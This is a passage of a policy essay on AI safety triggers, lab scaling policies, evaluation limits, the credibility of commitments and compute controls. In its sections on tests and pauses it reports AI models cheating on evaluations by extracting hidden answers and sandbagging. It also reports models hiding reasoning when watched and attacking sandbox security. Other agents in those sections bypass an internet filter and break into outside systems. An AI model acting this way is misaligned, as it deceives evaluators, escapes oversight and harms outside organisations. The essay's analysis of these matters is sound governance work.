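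Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy.

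The outside check was also slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At a doubling time of four months, those 16 weeks would use up nearly half of a fourfold buffer.

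### Tests near their limit

To place a model on a scale, a tester needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The best models now complete most of the long tasks in the best-known tests. METR says its current tasks are unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. In April, Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 66 hours, the model would be five and a half times as capable on this scale as it appeared, and it would have exceeded a fourfold buffer before anyone noticed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also said, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

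GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, caused a different problem by often cheating. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
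|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reliable |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. A trigger at 40 hours would have fired under only two of the three methods, so a developer with such a trigger would need to decide in advance how to count cheating.

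METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable and probably correct. But it means METR interpreted the test partly by assuming smooth growth, when the test's purpose in a policy of triggers is to catch growth that isn't smooth.

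AISI has had similar trouble with its hacking tests. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. An official who planned around a fourfold buffer would have counted on 16 months of warning in November and about nine in February. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups roughly agree on the speed, though they used different tasks and success rates.

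AISI cannot say whether the two latest models it tested belong to a new, faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. With the limit, the test understates what an attacker could do with more tokens, so a trigger based on it would fire late. AISI is building harder tests, including some in which the target defends itself.

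New tasks can change the estimated trend even when the models stay the same. When METR replaced its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A fourfold buffer lasts two doublings, so this revision alone would cut its warning from 330 days to 262.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model in February 2026, says that Apollo Research, an outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Rodriguez (2026), writing for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that Astra could tell it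 was being tested in about half of cases, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it.

This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that breaks into a browser has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. For capability triggers, the main worry is that a model might fail on purpose. Rodriguez mentions cases in which researchers caught models doing this when a high score would have kept the models from being released. Developers can try to draw out a hidden ability with further training, but they may not know that the model has one.

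A clean result on a test of behaviour is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 59 trials. This would normally rule out a rate of bad behaviour above 5%, at 95% confidence. If the model recognised half of the trials as tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only about 30 are informative, and they rule out rates above 9.5%. If it recognised every trial, the testers have learned nothing about how it behaves elsewhere.

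OpenAI built one such test after a hacking incident in July. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. That could be real progress, or Astra may have recognised some of the tests. METR similarly said that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it.

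### Buying time, and what it costs

The simplest response is to widen the buffer. Moving from fourfold to sixteenfold adds two doublings, or eight months at one doubling every four months, but it also subjects safe models to the restriction for those eight months. In the worked example, suppose each of the three links has an 80% chance of holding and the wider buffer raises the first, a timely warning, to 95%. Then *q* rises from 0.512 to 0.608, which is worth 4.7. Each extra percentage point of false alarms subtracts 0.285, so the wider buffer is worthwhile only if the false alarm rate, originally 10%, stays below about 26%.

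A developer or government can lower that cost by responding in stages. An early trigger could lead to more tests, hiring and work to prepare safeguards, and a later trigger could lead to restrictions. If the early response costs 1 instead of 30, a 50% false-alarm rate at that stage costs less than half a unit. Most of the benefit of a wide buffer probably comes from these low-cost early steps.

A second reply is to act on forecasts, as OpenAI promised to do in its first framework. This gains time only if the forecasts are good. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative. Other forecasts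 have missed by years. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks that the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Its authors had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but in 2026 they estimated that Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team did not expect the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Naam, by contrast, complains that well-known forecasts have run far ahead of real work. A forecast that is too low gives no extra warning, while one that is too high leads to restrictions on people because of a model nobody has built. Forecasts are therefore better for triggering preparation, where a mistake wastes some money and staff time, than for halting a product.

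Rodriguez describes a third approach, in which a company whose model reaches a dangerous level must stop making it more powerful until the company can prove that it can keep the model under control. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best data and the most money for tests. When the evidence is unclear, the doubt counts against release. Rodriguez likes the logic but thinks today's tests are not good enough to provide that proof. She adds that such checkpoints may come too late, since by then the model exists and somebody could steal it.

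The cost depends on what the developer must do while it lacks proof. If no safe model can pass, every safe model triggers the full restriction. In the worked example, with *q* at 0.9, learning first then costs 36.9, compared with 30 for restricting everything at once. Learning first has the lower cost only if the false alarm rate is below about 76%. ASL-3 cost far less, because Anthropic could add the safeguards and still sell the model. A burden of proof is easy to defend when failing to meet it means more filters and better security, but much harder to defend when it means a pause of unknown length and nobody knows what evidence would end it.

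### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

One carefully written trigger comes from finance. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries respond to epidemics, and arranged another $105 million of cover through related contracts. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would send it to the affected countries.

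Investors wanted conditions that nobody could dispute or manipulate, so the Bank relied on published counts of cases and deaths. For Ebola, the bonds would pay only if at least 250 people died, including at least 20 in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a few of them died in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund, which officials had more discretion to release, paid about $61 million.

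For a coronavirus, the conditions included 2,500 deaths, spread to a second country, continuing growth, and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. The firm that checked the conditions confirmed that the outbreak had met them on 17 April, when about 150,000 people had died. The payout was $195.84 million.

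The 12-week wait protected investors from paying for outbreaks that would fade on their own. But an epidemic that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. The Bank chose conditions that were easy to verify, and most of them measured damage that had already happened. An AI trigger based on incidents would have the same weakness, but the result of a capability test is much easier to dispute than a count of deaths.

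## Do commitments hold when the trigger is reached?

A timely warning doesn't help if the company that promised to act on it changes its mind. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why this happens in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, their 1977 paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. Once people have built houses, however, protecting them is the better choice, and the government pays. People foresee this, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today includes a step that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it.

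A company that promises to pause is in the same position as the government. Suppose, using invented figures, that the promise earns it goodwill worth 10, the trigger has a 20% chance of firing, and pausing would cost 40. The expected cost is 8, less than the value of the goodwill, so the promise is worth making. But when the trigger fires, the company already has the goodwill, and it compares the 40 with the damage from breaking its word. If that damage is 15, it breaks the promise. Outsiders who expect this will not give it the goodwill. The promise is believable only if the damage from breaking it would exceed 40.

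A developer that pauses probably loses more ground to competitors as models approach the trigger. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all of the competitor's research, it might gain several months from the same pause. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

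Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. AI companies' frameworks have no such delay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The change can take effect the day the company publishes it.

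### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The October 2024 version of the policy loosened some details, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed buffer.

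In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard that the model would have to meet. It reasoned that criminals were more likely to get help with weapons by jailbreaking the public model than by persuading an employee to steal the weights. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had also departed from a 2023 promise to define the next tier, ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it reached ASL-3, it had published general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the tests, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

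Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares it with the earlier policy. The main differences are these.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short | Required in two situations that depend on competitors |
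| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with stricter ones for more capable models | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A requirement at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written safety case due at the lower one | One threshold, set at about the old upper level |
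| Reporting | Reports tied to particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a public Roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

The two situations appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and in version 3.4. Both concern models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will also delay if its safeguards are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither rule applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, though it says one has not yet arisen. In that case, the policy allows a pause but does not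 require one.

The old policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote in the first version. The footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the American government. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards instead of strict ones, and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

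Anthropic rewrote its policy before it needed the escape clause, so it never used the clause. METR's original model for such a clause would have required a company to admit that its own work was no longer safe, which a rewrite does not require.

### The argument for the rewrite

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pressed for it for about a year. He thinks unilateral pauses usually do not help. He argues that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity, so mutual trust would not be enough to make everyone stop. He expects the pause would probably also help those companies raise money and recruit. He thinks the leader of a race can most credibly propose a draw.

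How much a pause helps depends on what competitors do next. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of two competitors has a 3% chance. The combined risk is about 6.9%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 5.9%. For the pause to increase the total, it would have to raise each competitor's risk from 3% to more than about 3.5%, for example because the careful developer's safety research stops or its customers move to less careful companies. That is possible but far from certain. The larger the careful developer's own share of the risk, the harder it is to argue that carrying on is safer.

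Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy discouraged honest assessment of the models. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have called for protection against state hackers, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that the research organisation RAND considers the highest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible" for any company.

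Commitments have a better record where the target was hard but achievable. The promise of ASL-3 safeguards led researchers to build filters that resist jailbreaks, and gave many departments a reason to cooperate on something none of them would have put first. The non-binding goals have produced some results too. Anthropic promised to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But such a goal doesn't compete with a product launch, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do when safety and revenue conflict.

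The argument from honesty applies whenever a company judges for itself whether it has reached a trigger with heavy consequences. The company can relieve the pressure by removing the consequences, or by keeping them and having someone else make the judgment. Karnofsky does not think outside reviewers are ready for this, because few organisations have both the expertise and the independence. Version 3.4 therefore requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information, although the Trust can ask for a review at other times.

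### A broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose. He still thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. He describes the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it would pause.

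Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise that the company would not keep. They argue that if no company can act safely alone, as Anthropic reasons, then it should campaign harder for regulation than it has. They also think it could have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

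The old promise may still have had some value even if everyone doubted it. In the opening illustration, a 15-point penalty is enough to make a company keep a promise that costs it 10 points, but not one that costs 40. The old policy may have been enough to secure a delay of some weeks. However, Karnofsky estimates that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the commitment link in the worked example was always weak. If the warning and the response are each 80% likely to succeed and the commitment holds only half the time, learning first has an expected cost of 39.3, compared with 30 for restricting now.

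### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has also revised thresholds as its models approached them. On 10 February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. The timing shows why outsiders find such changes hard to trust, but it does not prove a motive. Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite long before then, and Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

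The remaining threshold has changed twice since then. In April the test was whether AI progress had become twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI. In July Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. It explained that AI may only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, in which case progress would continue steadily rather than run away.

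This is a sensible reason, but the July definition is harder to meet. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before. If the other sources of progress had slowed by just 5%, that pace would be twice what it would have been without AI. That would meet the April definition if AI was a plausible cause, but not the July one. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

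In May, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became harder to reach in one way and easier in another. It used to cover significant help to a well-supported team, but now the model must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need. The weapon now need only be as destructive as Covid-19, whereas the earlier text described damage far beyond that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each change, so a careful reader can follow them. This is better than revising the threshold silently, though readers still cannot stop the company from changing it.

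### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to say publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards, and to keep them more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

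The same framework had stricter requirements at the Critical level than at High. Safeguards had to be in place during development as well as at release. OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for a Critical model. The halt would end once the company had written a standard that it judged adequate.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it said it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind. It started that run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3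 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

So the trigger did lead OpenAI to take costly action on the mere possibility that Astra was Critical. But the main pause ended before OpenAI formally labelled the model Critical. Rodriguez adds that the outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The framework left the release decision to OpenAI.

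More pauses followed within weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet, then questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

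### What set off the pauses

Anthropic has slowed down too. In August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would halt general releases of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also delayed the first stage of training for the next model by six weeks, to January. He called this a precaution and said no security or safety problem had prompted it. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that the delay may last longer and that smaller-scale research continues.

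Sorted by cause, the main actions of the two companies look like this.

| Action | What prompted it | Did a published threshold require a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could not rule out help with biological weapons | Yes |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 2026 | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Astra's abilities and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Partly |
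| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | Break-ins during tests | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September | Agents acting outside their limits | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor behaviour in internal tests | No |
| Anthropic halts releases and delays training, November | Precaution | Apparently not |

The last row is uncertain. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy by 19 November, the day its shares began trading. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had earlier told investors that no current model had crossed the threshold for automated research, but that it had not always been quick to notice faster progress. A threshold may therefore have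 influenced the November decision, although Amodei did not present it that way.

In the earlier comparison, fixed triggers did better than officials' judgement if they covered more than 62.5% of the likely dangers. Here, published thresholds account for two or three of seven actions. The sample is tiny, comes from two companies and counts responses rather than dangers, but it suggests that the published lists left out a lot. The thresholds concern models' capabilities, and most of the surprises of 2026 involved models acting without permission.

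Incidents may also make it easier for a company to stop. Nobody can easily deny that an agent has broken into another company's systems, whereas people can argue for months about whether a biology test shows real danger. Customers, politicians and staff expect a response, so the company faces more pressure to stop just when it has to decide. Developers could therefore add incidents to their frameworks as triggers. For example, if an agent reached a system outside its test environment, the company would stop all similar runs until it found out how. The first such incident would still do some damage, so the rule could only supplement capability tests.

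### Old thresholds that nobody acted on

Some writers on AI safety argue that companies should act on the triggers a cautious person would have written in 2020, before the present models existed, even though the companies never committed to them. Such a person would probably have written that development should pause if a model deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. Researchers have since seen models do such things in experiments. On this "retroactive" view, companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what to do. They should do so even though the examples are debatable, these writers argue, because the point of a trigger is to act when a model looks potentially dangerous.

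Writing triggers years in advance, with no product at stake, has some merit because it avoids a gradual shift in standards. Each generation of models makes the next one seem less alarming, and the people who set today's thresholds have grown used to behaviour that might once have shocked them.

But whoever writes a trigger retroactively already knows which triggers would have been reached, and can choose one with that knowledge. The proposed pause also has no clear end, since safety researchers may never agree. And the imagined author of 2020 might have been wrong about what a sign meant. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint for more testing instead, having decided that it did not require ASL-3 at the level it first had in mind. A policy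 of learning before acting has to allow revisions like this one. Such revisions would be easier to distinguish from those made for convenience if companies recorded, with each threshold, what evidence would persuade them to raise it.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California and New York have passed laws to discourage AI developers from breaking their safety commitments. California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would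 also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

Neither law would have prevented Anthropic's rewrite. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and Anthropic published both at once. Anthropic also has a separate document for meeting such laws, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the scaling policy. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value, which Scripps News puts at about $1.3 trillion. The laws mainly stop a company from lawfully ignoring its compliance framework without saying so.

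The European Union has stronger tools. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice agree to continue with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which might well exceed the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission has had these powers only since August.

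Kydland and Prescott's delay would address the weakness that all these laws share. A legislature could let developers tighten a framework immediately but make them wait, for example, six months before a looser one takes effect. Anthropic could have accepted this delay, since its rewrite took a year. But bad rules would also last longer. If abilities double every four months, they grow nearly threefold during the wait, and the company would be following a rule written for much weaker models. An exception for emergencies would help only if someone other than the company decided what counts as an emergency.

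### Evaluators inside the company

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's review of Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators with good access can achieve, although Anthropic treats it as separate from the new scheme. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much development had sped up, which nobody could have established from outside. But METR was there at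 Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic's redactions limited what it could publish. METR takes no payment for such work, which protects its independence, but a company that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back.

The rules in version 3.4 deal with some of this. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties there, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. But they cannot delay a model, so their influence depends on what employees, investors and governments do with the findings. Evaluators help most when a law or contract specifies what happens after they report that a model has crossed a threshold. Without such a law or contract, they do not make a company keep its promise. They do make it harder for the company to misjudge its models in its own favour, which answers half of Karnofsky's complaint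 about distorted judgement.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it morally binding. An auditor can check whether a company follows its procedures, but the accord doesn't specify any test result that should stop a model. In November Amodei asked for more, including mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company.

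He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and suggested that a law might start with 60 to 90 days. A fixed waiting period avoids much of the trouble with thresholds because it applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide whether a test result is serious enough to act on. The company also knows in advance how long the delay will be, and outsiders can check a date more easily than a judgement about risk. But the wait only creates time to look for problems, and if someone finds one, the company still has to decide whether to stop.

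### What happened when banks had a mandatory trigger

American bank regulation shows what can go wrong even when the law settles that decision. In the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which is based on a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. When capital falls below set ratios, the bank must limit its growth and produce a plan to restore its capital. If tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets, regulators must normally close the bank or take it over within 90 days. Regulators cannot drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient, so the system largely solves the problem of time inconsistency.

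The process did not prevent large losses in the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

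The capital trigger was reached too late, because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually show up before capital falls. By the time it does, the bank may be beyond saving. The auditors found that other measures, including earnings and liquidity (ready access to cash), helped predict failure. Regulators had often spotted the problems well in advance and had the power to act, but acted inconsistently. The weakness outlasted the crisis, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

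This is a warning against choosing an AI trigger mainly because a court could enforce it. Congress favored capital partly because accountants could measure it, but bank managers can keep the measured figure above the trigger by delaying admitting that loans have gone bad. AI developers have more control over what is measured, since they usually run the tests as well as report the results.

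## Can controls on computing power be ready in time?

Even if a warning comes in time and everyone keeps their promises, someone still needs a practical way to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help build one. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,224 when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

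The signatories fear that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, a signatory, wrote in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

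A week later, members of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that one crude tool already exists: the government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think this would need almost no preparation, legal questions aside, but they see it as a stopgap because it would also stop safe and useful research. Preparation would give governments a more precise and less disruptive tool.

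### Why controls start with chips

Nearly every plan for slowing AI relies on controlling compute. Someone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick, and researchers can change employers, but chips are physical objects that companies have to make, ship, house and power.

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three Berkeley professors write in Mint that ASML gets the mirrors for these machines from a single German company. Governments could therefore monitor new chips at a handful of sites, or stop production there in an emergency.

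Developers also need chips in large numbers. William Fithian, a statistician and one of the three professors, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Nobody could easily disguise a project of that size as another use of the chips.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges that tracking newly produced chips is considerably easier than finding chips that have already been sold. So every year without a register adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

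### Counting training runs and locating chips

The simplest tool is a duty to report large training runs. A developer can work out the size of a run from the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed the software achieves and how long the run lasts. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days. Because a developer plans all this in advance, it can notify the government before the run starts.

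The EU's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. The American government proposed a rule requiring regular reports on large training runs but later withdrew it. Reporting takes developers little effort, but it depends on their honesty, since the government learns only about the runs they declare.

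Location checks could reveal some undeclared chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that researchers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be busy. A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and leaving it on a computer in Malaysia, so the method also depends on how well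 the manufacturer protects the key.

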